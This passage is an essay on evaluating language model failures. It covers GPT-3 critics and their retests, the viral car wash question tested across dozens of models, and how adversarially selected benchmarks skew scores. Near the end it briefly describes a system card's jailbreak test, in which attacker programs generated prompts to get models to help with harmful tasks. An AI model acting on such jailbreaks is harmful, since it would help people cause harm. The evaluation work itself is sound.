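That is a good argument for "can't reliably". A person who needs advice about a drink doesn't already know the answer, so they can't keep rewording the question until GPT-3 gets it right. But the argument doesn't support "can't", because a single good wording could refute that claim. This success was weak evidence anyway, since a guess between two options is right half the time.

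Other users had been rewording Marcus's earlier examples, which he had published in January 2020 to show the limits of GPT-2. In the online discussion *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, one user put several of them to GPT-3 as questions to a fictional Stephen Hawking, whom the prompt described as very smart and willing to answer silly questions. Hawking correctly answered that a falling anvil will crush a foot and that a bottle of hydrochloric acid will kill. The user reported that GPT-3 had handled all the examples well, but in the transcript Hawking counted eight cookies on three plates that held one each. GPT-3 then wrote the user's next line too, which gave the correct total.

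Several people in the discussion rerolled answers, discarding one and drawing another. One did so about once in every four or five inputs. Another asked GPT-3 to continue a logic puzzle about two invented words. The first answer seemed to show "total understanding", but several rerolls then produced nonsense. The user concluded that GPT-3 was capable of sophisticated logic but was imitating a human who wasn't. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit a lucky first answer. Gwern's rule about successes is little help here, because a user who can change the wording, reroll and judge an open-ended answer has many chances to get a good result by luck.

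### Retests in 2022

By 2022 anyone could use GPT-3, and OpenAI had released newer versions. In January of that year, the economist Gary Smith asked it four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. It answered yes in two different ways, no once, and "Do you have a TV?" once. He asked twice more in March, and both times GPT-3 advised against it. Smith also noticed answers improving overnight. One day GPT-3 gave no definite answer on whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, and the next day it chose the match. He concluded that OpenAI's contractors were writing corrections by hand.

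*Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a blog post about Smith's findings, at first accepted that explanation. Then a reader asked the campfire question several times in a row. Some answers recommended a match, and one said that either a match or a bat would do. The overnight "correction" Smith saw could therefore have been an ordinary difference between two attempts. OpenAI denied employing people to edit answers, and Smith withdrew the claim.

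Another of his comparisons is harder to attribute to chance. In January he got eight silly answers to a question about a supposed correlation between Donald Trump's tweets and the temperature in Pyongyang. In March every answer from GPT-3 was that there was no known reason for it. Such a consistent change suggests a new version of the model, but nobody outside OpenAI could confirm that.

In June the blogger Scott Alexander gave a newer GPT-3 nine prompts that Marcus had published as GPT-2 failures. In *My Bet*, he judged that it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. For example, when adding one trophy to two, GPT-2 had answered five, but the newer model answered three. He also tried a similar example of his own for each prompt, to check whether OpenAI had added Marcus's examples to the training data, and found no sign that it had.

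Alexander then retested the six failures from the 2020 article. Four of the new answers were clearly right. He gave half a point for the lawyer, because GPT-3's answer still had him wearing a bathing suit to court but included a warning that this was not normal attire. GPT-3 got the sixth wrong, writing that Jack, who already has a top, would like a bottom. The total was 4.5 out of 6. Alexander said that this didn't prove Marcus wrong about intelligence, but that the particular failures kept disappearing within a year or two, so they couldn't be evidence of whatever these models would always lack.

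Two of the four clear successes in Alexander's retest were the dining table and lemonade prompts, which the 2020 model had already got right at its other setting. Retesting the old model would probably have produced some successes too. Davis raised a related objection, which *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) sets out in full. Alexander had retested only prompts that the old version got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not decline. If a new version had gained ten correct answers and lost ten others, his method would have shown only the gains.

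To fix this, Davis and Marcus tested the newer model on 80 prompts, nearly the whole original set without its duplicates, at a temperature of 0.7. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate rose from 45% to 50%, which they called "only a slight improvement", although the new model went off topic much less and its mistakes were subtler.

But the 45% mixes two settings, and the 2022 run used only one. With the 2020 grades separated, the comparison changes:

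| Run | Tests | Success | Flawed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, temperature 0 | 82 | 48 (59%) | 5 (6%) | 29 (35%) |
| 2020, temperature 0.7 | 75 | 23 (31%) | 11 (15%) | 41 (55%) |
| 2020, both together | 157 | 71 (45%) | 16 (10%) | 70 (45%) |
| 2022, temperature 0.7 | 80 | 40 (50%) | 8 (10%) | 32 (40%) |

The closest match to the 2022 run is the 2020 run at temperature 0.7. Between those two runs, successes rose from 31% to 50%, an improvement of 19 percentage points instead of five. Compared with the 2020 run at temperature zero, the new model would seem to have got worse. Other sampling settings also differed between the 0.7 run and the 2022 run, and the graders knew which version they were grading. Still, the comparison suggests that the model had improved considerably on these prompts, though less than Alexander's six examples implied.

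The full rerun did find apparent regressions. In 2020, GPT-3 correctly answered that six frogs on a log, minus two and plus three, make seven. In 2022 it answered five, but the temperature had changed from 0 to 0.7, which may explain the difference. A better example is a story about a walker who has gone too far north. GPT-3 passed it at both settings in 2020, and Marcus and Davis had picked it out as one of the more impressive successes. In 2022 GPT-3 advised the walker to continue north. This was still a single attempt, and Davis and Marcus noted that results would vary if someone ran the prompts again.

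Both sides tested the same six prompts in 2022, and their results differed on two. Davis and Marcus got three successes, one flawed answer and two failures. On the grape juice prompt, Alexander's answer was clearly right, while theirs warned, a little implausibly, that the drink wouldn't taste great. On the lawyer prompt, the two answers began with almost the same 15 words, but Alexander gave his half a point and Davis and Marcus failed theirs, which had added that a court might allow bathing suits in hot weather.

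### Questions that make no sense

A smaller dispute was about nonsense questions. In 2020 Kevin Lacker, a programmer, gave GPT-3 an informal Turing test. It answered simple factual questions well, but when given nonsense questions, it replied that the sun has one eye and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. These answers made it look as though GPT-3 couldn't tell sense from nonsense.

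Nick Cammarata of OpenAI suspected that the prompt was the problem, because GPT-3 was continuing a transcript in which questions got answers and nothing suggested that the answerer could object. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes how he added two examples and an introduction saying that the AI answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense. GPT-3 began to reject absurd questions. Cammarata had not tried many prompts and thought he might have been lucky, so the post also reports a further test, run at temperature zero with more examples in the prompt. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. The nonsense question it missed was how to calculate the volume of a square.

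This refutes the claim that GPT-3 couldn't tell sense from nonsense at all. But a model that said "yo be real" to everything would have scored 15 out of 15 on the nonsense, so the sensible questions matter just as much, and some of those results were odd. GPT-3 at first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" Both "How" examples in the prompt were nonsense. It answered correctly after two sensible "How" questions were added, and this counts among the 29 successes. The post also reports eight sensible questions that resembled the nonsense examples in the prompt. GPT-3 rejected six of them, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" and "Where do people learn to play piano?" The 29-out-of-36 score excludes these six.

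Two years later, Davis (2022) proposed that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He predicted that it would reject questions that were meaningful but unusual, and wrote some to test this. His prompt allowed a third reply, "I don't know", so that GPT-3 could distinguish a nonsensical question from one it couldn't answer. As predicted, GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when he asked whether there are as many muses as planets, and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It replied "I don't know" when he asked whether Homer had quoted the Gettysburg Address, and whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. It gave an actual answer to seven questions and got five right.

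Davis reported every question he had tried with this prompt and concluded that GPT-3 was doing better than chance at telling the three categories apart but was "certainly not reliable". The evidence supports about that much. The extra option may have made GPT-3 more likely to answer that it didn't know. Davis also chose questions he expected to cause trouble, so the results don't give a failure rate for ordinary use. They do show that Cammarata's prompt had partly replaced one kind of error with another.

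### Marcus's defence, and GPT-4

Marcus answered Alexander the day after the retest, in *What does it mean when an AI fails*. He wrote that the examples illustrated a general weakness in understanding the physical and psychological world, and he saw no reason to think that weakness had gone away. Whether particular strings of text would keep causing errors was, he said, never the question. He accepted that GPT-3 was now more likely to get any given example right. He also said that he and Davis had depended on favours from people with access to GPT-3, and that their roughly 150 tests were enough to form a good hunch but not to be sure that any single example would hold up.

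The point about access is fair. OpenAI promised Marcus an invitation in 2020 and never sent one, and outsiders can't measure a failure rate properly if they have to ask a friend to run each prompt. But lack of access doesn't explain why the critics kept no record of the prompts they dropped after trying them on AI Dungeon.

The distinction between particular strings and a general weakness is also reasonable. A teacher will use particular sums to show that a pupil can't do fractions, and the pupil may later memorise those sums. Evidence of a general weakness therefore has to come from many new examples of the same kind. The eclipse questions come closest to providing it. GPT-3 failed all eight attempts in 2020 and all four in the 2022 rerun. *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (Davis, 2022) added four more with the instruction "Let's think step by step", which was known to help with reasoning problems,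 and GPT-3 failed those too. Sixteen failures across two versions and several ways of asking are good evidence that GPT-3 couldn't reliably work out what an astronaut would see. However, they cover only one small topic, which many people would also find difficult.

Results on other new examples were less consistent. Davis asked when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again, and GPT-3 said it would take nine months for a new cow to be born. When he asked instead whether the dead cow would ever be alive again, it said no. Davis described this collection as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure", and he had left out about ten right answers to one of the stories.

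In 2020 Marcus and Davis also made claims about particular prompts. They wrote that the story about Jack's present, which comes from a 1972 doctoral thesis, was still out of reach for AI language technology nearly 50 years later. But their record shows that GPT-3 passed one version of the story at the 0.7 setting, with output suggesting that Jack would make the buyer feel bad for giving him another top.

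Marcus ended with a prediction about GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He offered to bet Alexander that, given unrestricted access, he and Davis would find lots of failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he expected the same thing, so the bet couldn't have settled much between them. Two practised searchers could collect a good number of failures in a day from a model that was right 98% of the time, so winning would have shown little more than "can't perfectly". Marcus's other remarks were more informative because they were guesses about a failure rate, which someone could measure. He thought GPT-4 might make fewer howlers per attempt, and that it might take three paragraphs to trip it up instead of one.

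GPT-4 came out in March 2023. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that, given a short instruction to complete the prompts concisely, the model answered all 15 prompts from Alexander's post correctly, including the one about Jack. Commenters pointed out that the examples were famous by then and might have been in the training data, perhaps with corrections. One of them reworded a couple and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Even without contamination, 15 successes in 15 tries would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 18% by the usual 95% bound, and these 15 prompts were not a random sample and included no eclipse question.

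Marcus soon presented new failures in which GPT-4 picked the wrong word or letter out of a sentence. Commenters attributed some of these to models reading text as tokens instead of letters. The errors were real, but they were not the failures of physical or causal reasoning that Marcus had predicted. Davis also went on testing newer models, and his *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists work up to July 2025 on school and undergraduate mathematics, metre and rhyme, and pictures of objects with unusual parts. The list has no later rerun of the 2020 prompts, which would have been the most direct test of whether the general weakness had outlasted the failures on particular examples.

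### Successes picked from many tries

People who admired these models selected their evidence too. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published several striking samples of the model's writing and stated how many tries each had taken. The most famous, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, was the best of ten. An essay against recycling took 25 tries, while a report of stolen nuclear material was a first attempt. OpenAI said the model produced reasonable text about half the time on subjects common in its training data, and it also released unselected samples.

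Few later enthusiasts were as careful. *The Generative Age*, a blog page that includes an imaginary GPT-3 interview with the emperor Marcus Aurelius, tells readers that it shows the best responses but not how many it chose from. When a Google researcher published impressive conversations with the company's LaMDA model, the critic who wrote *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* twice asked Google for unedited output and got no reply.

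A count of tries limits what a reader can conclude from a selected sample, though it doesn't make the sample typical. If GPT-2 wrote something as good as the unicorn story only once in 200 tries, ten tries would have a 5% chance of producing one. So the label makes a success rate much below 0.5% unlikely. It doesn't show that the rate was near 50%, or count any other prompts that OpenAI may have tried and abandoned.

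## One viral failure retested: the car wash question

Most of the people arguing over GPT-3 had results from only one or two attempts at each prompt. By 2026 anyone could ask dozens of models the same question as often as they liked, and several people retested a failure this way after it spread online that February. A Mastodon user had told four chatbots about wanting to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked, "Should I walk or drive?" Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, names the chatbots as ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral. All four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

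The question was already circulating before the post went up on 15 February. On 13 February the Taiwanese journalist 柯 (2026), in *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？*, reported that a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer had spread on X. When a Taiwanese influencer then tried a Chinese version, ChatGPT said to walk, but Google's Gemini said to drive and asked whether the user planned to wash the car by telekinesis. Some readers replied that their own ChatGPT had got it right. These reports suggested that not every model failed the question and that ChatGPT did not fail it every time.

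The four wrong answers on Mastodon prove "can't perfectly" for those four products, but like other posted failures, they are poor evidence of how often each product fails.

### Fifty-three models, tested once and then ten times

Four days after the Mastodon post, a larger test was published by Opper, a company that sells developers access to many firms' models through a single gateway. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich describes giving each model the question with no other instructions. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and explain its reasoning in a separate field. All other settings were left at their defaults.

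On a single run, 11 models chose "drive" and 42 chose "walk". Each model then had ten more runs:

| Right answers in ten runs | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

The five models with perfect scores were Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and the small, older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. The overall success rate barely changed with repetition, from 21% on the first run (11 out of 53) to 20% over the next ten (106 out of 530), although Wunderlich writes that the results "got worse". Some individual models did perform differently when retested. GPT-5 passed the first run but failed three of the next ten, while GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, failed the first run and then passed six of ten.

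Perplexity's Sonar passed the single run, then failed all ten later runs. Its one right answer was based on the argument that driving 50 metres is cleaner than walking, because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. Its later answers contained much the same argument but ended with "walk". Harding and Sharadin's non-coincidence condition excludes this sort of accidental success.

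The 33 models that scored zero did worse than chance. With two possible answers, random guessing would get about five out of ten right, and would get none right only once in 1,024 tries. These models weren't guessing, so something about the question was pushing them towards the wrong answer. Wunderlich says at one point that the right answer "isn't accessible" to them, which is a claim of "can't", but later says that models don't fail this question for lack of capability. The test doesn't establish the first statement. Ten failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to 26% with the same prompt, and they don't show how the models would do with other prompts. For these 33 models, the result supports "can't reliably" on this one question, in this format and at default settings.

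The format may have affected the results. If a model had to fill in its choice first, the reasoning it wrote afterwards couldn't affect that choice. Wunderlich doesn't say which field came first. Some models also reason privately before they answer, but not all of them do so by default.

Readers soon got correct answers from models that had scored zero. One person asked GPT-5.2 the question ten times with reasoning mode on and got "drive" every time. Ten out of ten is far better than guessing, so if the report is accurate, it refutes "can't" for that model. Another reader added a hint that this was a trick question, and a version of Grok that had scored zero then passed, although Claude Haiku still answered "walk". The Grok result is weaker evidence, because when there are only two options and one looks obvious, calling the question a trick nearly gives away the answer.

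The article recommends adding background information to prompts as a remedy, and Opper sells tools for doing this. That commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about the advice, but not to doubt the counts, because Opper published the data from every run.

### Is it a trick question?

Many people objected that the question is unfair because nobody who wants to wash a car at a car wash needs to ask whether to bring it. A listener who takes the question seriously may therefore imagine a situation where walking makes sense, such as the car already being there. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the researcher Marina Danilevsky describes such puzzles as tests of whether a model can tell what a user means. She doubts that getting a wrong answer out of a model achieves much, because you can get one out of a person too.

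A blog post, *The Car Wash Test*, uses the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation to argue the opposite. If a speaker mentions nothing unusual, the listener should assume there is nothing unusual. Here, that means assuming that the user is with the car, that the car works, and that the user wants to wash it at the nearby car wash. On this view, the wording contains no trick, and answering requires only ordinary facts.

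The models' explanations support the second view. "Walk" would have been a sensible answer if a model had assumed that the car was already at the car wash, but the wrong answers in Opper's test cited the short distance, saving fuel and helping the environment. In a separate experiment, Jo sorted the failures and found that about 70% treated the question as one about distance, and another 20% added reasons such as fuel. In the remaining 10%, the answers mentioned that the car had to be there and still recommended walking. One of these told the user to walk there and then drive through the wash bay.

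People get the question wrong too. Opper had the survey company Rapidata put the same two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". Seven of the 53 models did better. Rapidata shows its questions in phone apps to people who agree to answer them instead of watching adverts, so some respondents probably tapped a button without reading. But careless tapping could explain the whole result only if 57% of respondents tapped at random and everyone else chose "drive".

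Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5, with seven right answers out of ten, was about as reliable as the average person, but the two figures measure different things. GPT-5 changed its answer when asked the same question again. Each person answered only once, so 71.5% is the share of people who were right, and we can't tell from it whether the same person would change their answer if asked again.

The objection is stronger when critics generalise from the car wash question. People rarely need to ask it, so its failure rate doesn't measure how often models fail on ordinary requests.

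### One model, several prompts

Jo tested whether other instructions would change the answer. The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models that scored zero in Opper's test, and put the car wash 100 metres away instead of 50. Jo asked the question 20 times with each of six sets of instructions, at a temperature of 0.7.

The most effective addition to the prompt was STAR, a four-step method people use to prepare for job interviews. The model had to describe the situation, task, action and result before giving advice. STAR doesn't mention cars, while other versions of the prompt included facts about an imaginary user, including that her Honda Civic was parked in the driveway.

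*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a follow-up in March, switched to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and compared the short STAR prompt with the working prompt of an interview-coaching app. The app's prompt contained the same four steps among more than 60 lines of other instructions.

| Model | Instructions | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | None | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role of expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
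| Sonnet 4.5 | Role and facts about the user | 6 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role and STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role, STAR and facts about the user | 19 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | All of these and further background | 20 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Role and STAR | 100 of 100 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | STAR inside the long prompt, first profile | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | STAR inside the long prompt, second profile | 6 of 20 |

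Sonnet 4.5's 17 correct answers out of 20 refute "can't". Guessing between two answers would produce a score that high only about once in 800 experiments. The model's descriptions of the task suggest why STAR helped. It described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes, and as getting the person there in the three failures. Even with no instructions, the model corrected itself in 19 of 20 cases when Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. Jo acknowledges that this is a leading question, but the model evidently had the relevant fact available.

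Jo's first scoring program searched each reply for "walk" and "drive" and marked any reply containing both as ambiguous. Good answers tend to discuss both options, so every set of instructions scored 0%. Anyone who trusted the program would have wrongly concluded that none of the instructions helped.

In the March study, Jo blames the low scores on instructions in the long prompt such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In one informal trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, concluded that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving. The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't separate the effect of these instructions from that of others in the prompt, which also told the model to play a job candidate and keep most answers to 30 to 60 words. Removing one instruction at a time would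 show which ones lowered the scores.

Jo also suggests that the newer model made better use of STAR, since the score rose from 85% to 100%. But the March study has no run of Sonnet 4.6 without instructions, so the newer model might have done well without STAR. The study does show how much a claim about reliability depends on the prompt. With the short prompt, the model succeeded 100 times in a row, which puts its failure rate below about 3%, but inside the app it couldn't reliably answer the same question.

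### Varying the distance

Jo's experiments changed the instructions around the question. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, changed the question itself, to find out whether the answer depended on the car or on the distance. They used seven models whose weights anyone can download, five from the Qwen family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. Instead of letting a model write a reply, they added the word "Final:" after the question and read off the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. The score was

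$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

A positive score means the model gives "walk" the higher probability, and zero means both answers are equally likely. At 100 metres, six of the seven models gave "walk" the higher probability in all six wordings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2 (odds of about 9 to 1) to 13.8 (about a million to 1). The same six models did almost as badly on questions about refuelling a car and replacing a flat tyre. Across all three topics, they gave the right answer the higher probability on only 9 of 108 prompts.

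Li and colleagues then varied the distance to the car wash, using 14 values between 10 metres and 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked whether to walk or drive to a coffee shop at the same distances. A model that took into account that the car had to be there would favour "drive" at every distance to the car wash. If it relied mostly on distance instead, its answers to both questions would follow a similar curve, perhaps with a somewhat weaker preference for walking to the car wash.

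All seven models showed the second pattern. Mentioning the car wash moved the whole curve towards "drive" by a roughly constant amount, but the answer still depended on distance. The six failing models began answering "drive" only at some distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, and they gave that correct answer largely because the walk had become long.

The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred "drive" at every distance to the car wash, but its curve had the same shape as the others. It had little preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to produce "drive". Its success on the car wash question therefore wasn't good evidence that it had taken the car into account. In Opper's test, which used different wording and asked for a written answer, it answered correctly in one of ten runs.

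This method measures a model's immediate answer, before it can work anything out. The results support "can't reliably" for six models over several wordings at short distances, but only for immediate answers.

### New questions of the same kind

To look for a more general weakness, Li and colleagues also wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions and had people check them. In one question of each pair, an unstated fact rules out the tempting option. In the other, changing a word or two removes the obstacle, such as replacing a couch that is too heavy to carry with a lamp. They fixed the questions before running any model on them, so they didn't select questions that models had failed.

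In July 2026 they tested ten models on the pairs, seven times each. Sixteen pairs had the same structure as the car wash question, where some object had to be at the destination. When the obstacle applied, the models chose correctly in 73% of attempts on these 16 pairs, compared with 92% to 100% on the other kinds. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models said "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

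Scores varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 16 questions correctly every time, while GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%. GPT-5.4 usually failed eight of the questions and usually passed the other eight, so its score doesn't reflect random guessing, and asking it again would have helped very little. These results support "can't reliably" for GPT-5.4 on a whole group of questions, a claim that screenshots of the car wash question alone couldn't support, however many there were.

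The paired versions exposed the opposite mistake as well. With the obstacle removed, the models still chose the more laborious option in 12% to 39% of attempts, while human raters did so in 10%. Opus 4.6 never missed an obstacle that was there, but in 18% of attempts it acted as if there were one when there wasn't. Li and colleagues measure how well a model tells the two situations apart by subtracting one rate from the other:

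$$S = P(\text{laborious option}\mid\text{obstacle}) - P(\text{laborious option}\mid\text{no obstacle})$$

A model that always says "drive" gets every question like the car wash one right but scores zero on this measure. Neither Opper nor Jo asked a matching question to which the right answer was "walk", such as whether to walk or drive 50 metres to buy a gift card at the car wash, so some of the successes they recorded may have come from a general preference for driving.

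The matching questions also allow a stricter test of prompts. Li and colleagues tried three sets of instructions, one of which asked the model to break the goal into steps, on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved the difference between the two rates, by four percentage points. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't among the four models, so this doesn't contradict Jo's result. But it does mean that getting more right answers to questions with an obstacle isn't enough to show that a prompt fixes the failure.

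The researchers' own version of the car wash question didn't make it into the final 100 because it failed their checks with human raters, even after a rewrite. Those checks covered agreement, confidence and natural wording in both versions of a pair. The published record doesn't show which check the question failed, so its exclusion isn't evidence that people found the famous question ambiguous.

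### Whether the models had the knowledge

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) open *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* with the question as an example of what they call salience bias, in which prominent details such as numbers distract a model from an unstated condition. They tested 12 models on 1,145 other problems, each built around something impossible, such as using a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the impossibility and declined to go along with it in 54.8% of cases. The researchers had kept problems that a strong model failed, and they say the set doesn't estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use.

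They argue that models have the necessary knowledge but fail to apply it. To test this, they took cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem and carried on anyway, and asked each model about the underlying fact without the task. Each model answered correctly in more than 90% of its cases.

That refutes "doesn't know" for those cases, but it isn't surprising, because the models had already mentioned the problem in their first answers. In a further 29% to 60% of answers, depending on the model, the model showed no sign of noticing anything wrong. Wu and colleagues didn't re-ask those, so the experiment can't show whether the models lacked the knowledge there. The best evidence about the car wash question itself still comes from Jo, who found that a model that had failed 20 times out of 20 succeeded when its instructions made it state the task.

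### Newer models and a famous question

By spring 2026 newer models had come out, and the question had become well known. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, by the blogger chorrocks, reports 89 single runs in ordinary chat apps between March and May. In this version of the question, the car is dirty and the car wash is 100 feet away. In the May runs, GPT-5.5 failed with thinking off and passed with it on, while GPT-5.4 failed in both modes. Claude Opus 4.7 passed when the app let it decide how much to think. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus failed in all three of its modes.

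This partly supports Chris Hay, another researcher in IBM's article, who says that the failures typically come from smaller models or models with thinking switched off. But size doesn't predict failure well. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had a perfect score in Opper's test, and the smallest Qwen model that chorrocks tried did better than the largest.

Single runs also make it hard to detect change. DeepSeek R1 failed in April and passed in May, which chorrocks attributes to an update. A model that was right half the time would fail and then pass in one case out of four without any update. In another set of runs, four GPT models with thinking off gave the same wrong answer, word for word. chorrocks suspects the app was sending all four through one shared route, in which case they count as one failure.

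Another difficulty is that the question is now famous. Danilevsky says that it no longer works as a test because it has been on Reddit and "It's been learned." The failures in May show that not every model had learned it, but a right answer had certainly become less informative. The model might have seen the explanation in its training data, or an assistant with web search might look it up. One user who asked Google's AI search about the puzzle got the right answer along with a summary of the viral test. Such a success is like Kevin's with his memorised vases. Fame doesn't make a failure less informative in the same way, since a model that still answers "walk" has failed even though the right answer is widely available.

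New questions with the same structure largely avoid this problem, so the July results are more useful than retesting the original question would be. They are also the newest controlled results, but they don't cover models released since then.

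## Questions chosen because models fail them, and samples of ordinary requests

Li and colleagues chose their everyday questions before running any model on them. Many test makers instead use adversarial selection, choosing questions because models fail them, so even the best models of the day score low on their tests. Measuring how often a model fails in use requires a sample of ordinary requests.

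### How adversarial selection works

Some tests contain only questions that models have failed. Someone writes a question and its correct answer, then tries the question on one or more models. If a model gets it right, the writer drops the question or changes it and tries again. If the models fail, the writer keeps it, usually after a reviewer has looked at the answer.

*Adversarial NLI* (2019) applied the procedure to natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In three rounds, people wrote items intended to make a model answer wrongly. After each round the researchers trained a new model and set aside a new test set, so the next round's writers worked against a stronger model.

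Test makers turned to this method because their older tests had become too easy. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) gives the example of SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests. Its organisers asked other researchers for tasks in 2019 but had to leave out most of those submitted, because a model called BERT already did at least as well on them as a majority vote of human workers.

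Easy tests also need to be very large. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand items are enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 81%, but that detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. Removing the items that models already get right is an easy way to avoid needing such a large test.

Researchers still commonly choose questions because models fail them. OpenAI used a model's answers to choose the short factual questions in its SimpleQA test. Wu and colleagues kept problems that a strong model failed. Google researchers built Humanity's First Exam (2026) from questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had got wrong.

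### Scores depend on which model did the filtering

Suppose models A and B each answer 90% of a large pool of questions correctly and always fail the same 10% on every attempt. If A's failures are independent of B's, B fails one in ten of the questions that A fails. A tester who keeps only the questions that A failed will report 0% for A and 90% for B. Filtering with B instead reverses the result. Real models share many of their errors, so the gap is usually smaller, but it still favours the model that wasn't used for filtering.

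Bowman points out in *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks* that a tester could also build a test from the questions a person gets wrong, and that anyone who makes mistakes would score zero on it. Bowman concludes that the absolute score on such a test is "meaningless as a measure of model performance."

Bowman and Dahl add that adversarial selection can reward a new model for making different errors from the filtering model, even if it doesn't make fewer. If the new model fails on questions that the filtering model could answer, the test won't show it, because those questions aren't included. The filter can also remove every question about a skill that is essential to the task if the filtering model has mastered it.

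Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured these effects in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They took four existing tests, two of inference and two of common sense, and filtered each one separately with each of 18 models. Their algorithm trained many simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of the items, then removed the items that the classifiers usually got right. They then scored all 18 models on the remaining items.

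On one of the inference tests, most of the models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, on a task where guessing gets about 33%. The models and the remaining questions hadn't changed, so the whole drop came from the choice of which questions to keep.

The ranking of the models also changed depending on which model had done the filtering, and models that shared a base with the filtering model were the most disadvantaged. Phang and colleagues suggest that rankings may also change because, when every model scores near chance, a few questions can move a model several places. Either way, the ranking on a heavily filtered test is a poor guide to which model is better. Phang and colleagues found similar signs in two tests that people had written to make models fail, *Adversarial NLI* and one other, but two tests are too few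 for a firm conclusion.

The same bias can make a company's new model look better than its old one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, includes a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to help with something harmful. Attacker programs had generated the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Those models refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI says is to be expected for this reason. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra. This guards against Astra having been trained on them, but they were still designed to defeat the older models.

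### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the best-known test of this kind, *Humanity's Last Exam*, for the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Leading models already scored over 90% on MMLU, a popular exam covering many subjects, and the organisers wanted a much harder test. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, mostly at graduate level or above, competing for $500,000 in prizes.

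Before anyone could submit a question, a program tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and on two more OpenAI models if the question had no image. Every model had to get a question with a short exact answer wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions met these conditions. Human reviewers then chose among them. The first release, in January 2025, had 3,000 questions, and the current version has 2,500.

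| Model | Score | Helped to filter the questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | Yes |
| Grok 2 | 3.0% | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% | No |
| o1 | 8.0% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | No |
| o3-mini, high setting (text questions only) | 13.4% | No |

Four of these models had already failed nearly every question in the test, so they could score above zero only if their answers changed on a second try or they guessed correctly. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design" and warn that small changes near zero aren't strong evidence of progress.

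"Partially" seems right. The questions were very hard for the models of the time. If the filtering models had failed mostly by chance, regression to the mean would have made their scores much higher on the second run. Grok 2 took no part in the filtering and still got only 3%.

But they were hard because contributors had discarded the easier ones. More than 80% of logged attempts never reached a reviewer, presumably mostly because a model had answered correctly. So experts trying to write questions that models couldn't answer succeeded in fewer than one attempt in five. That share is approximate, and some of the attempts may have been versions of the same question, but it gives a very different impression of the models than a score of 3%.

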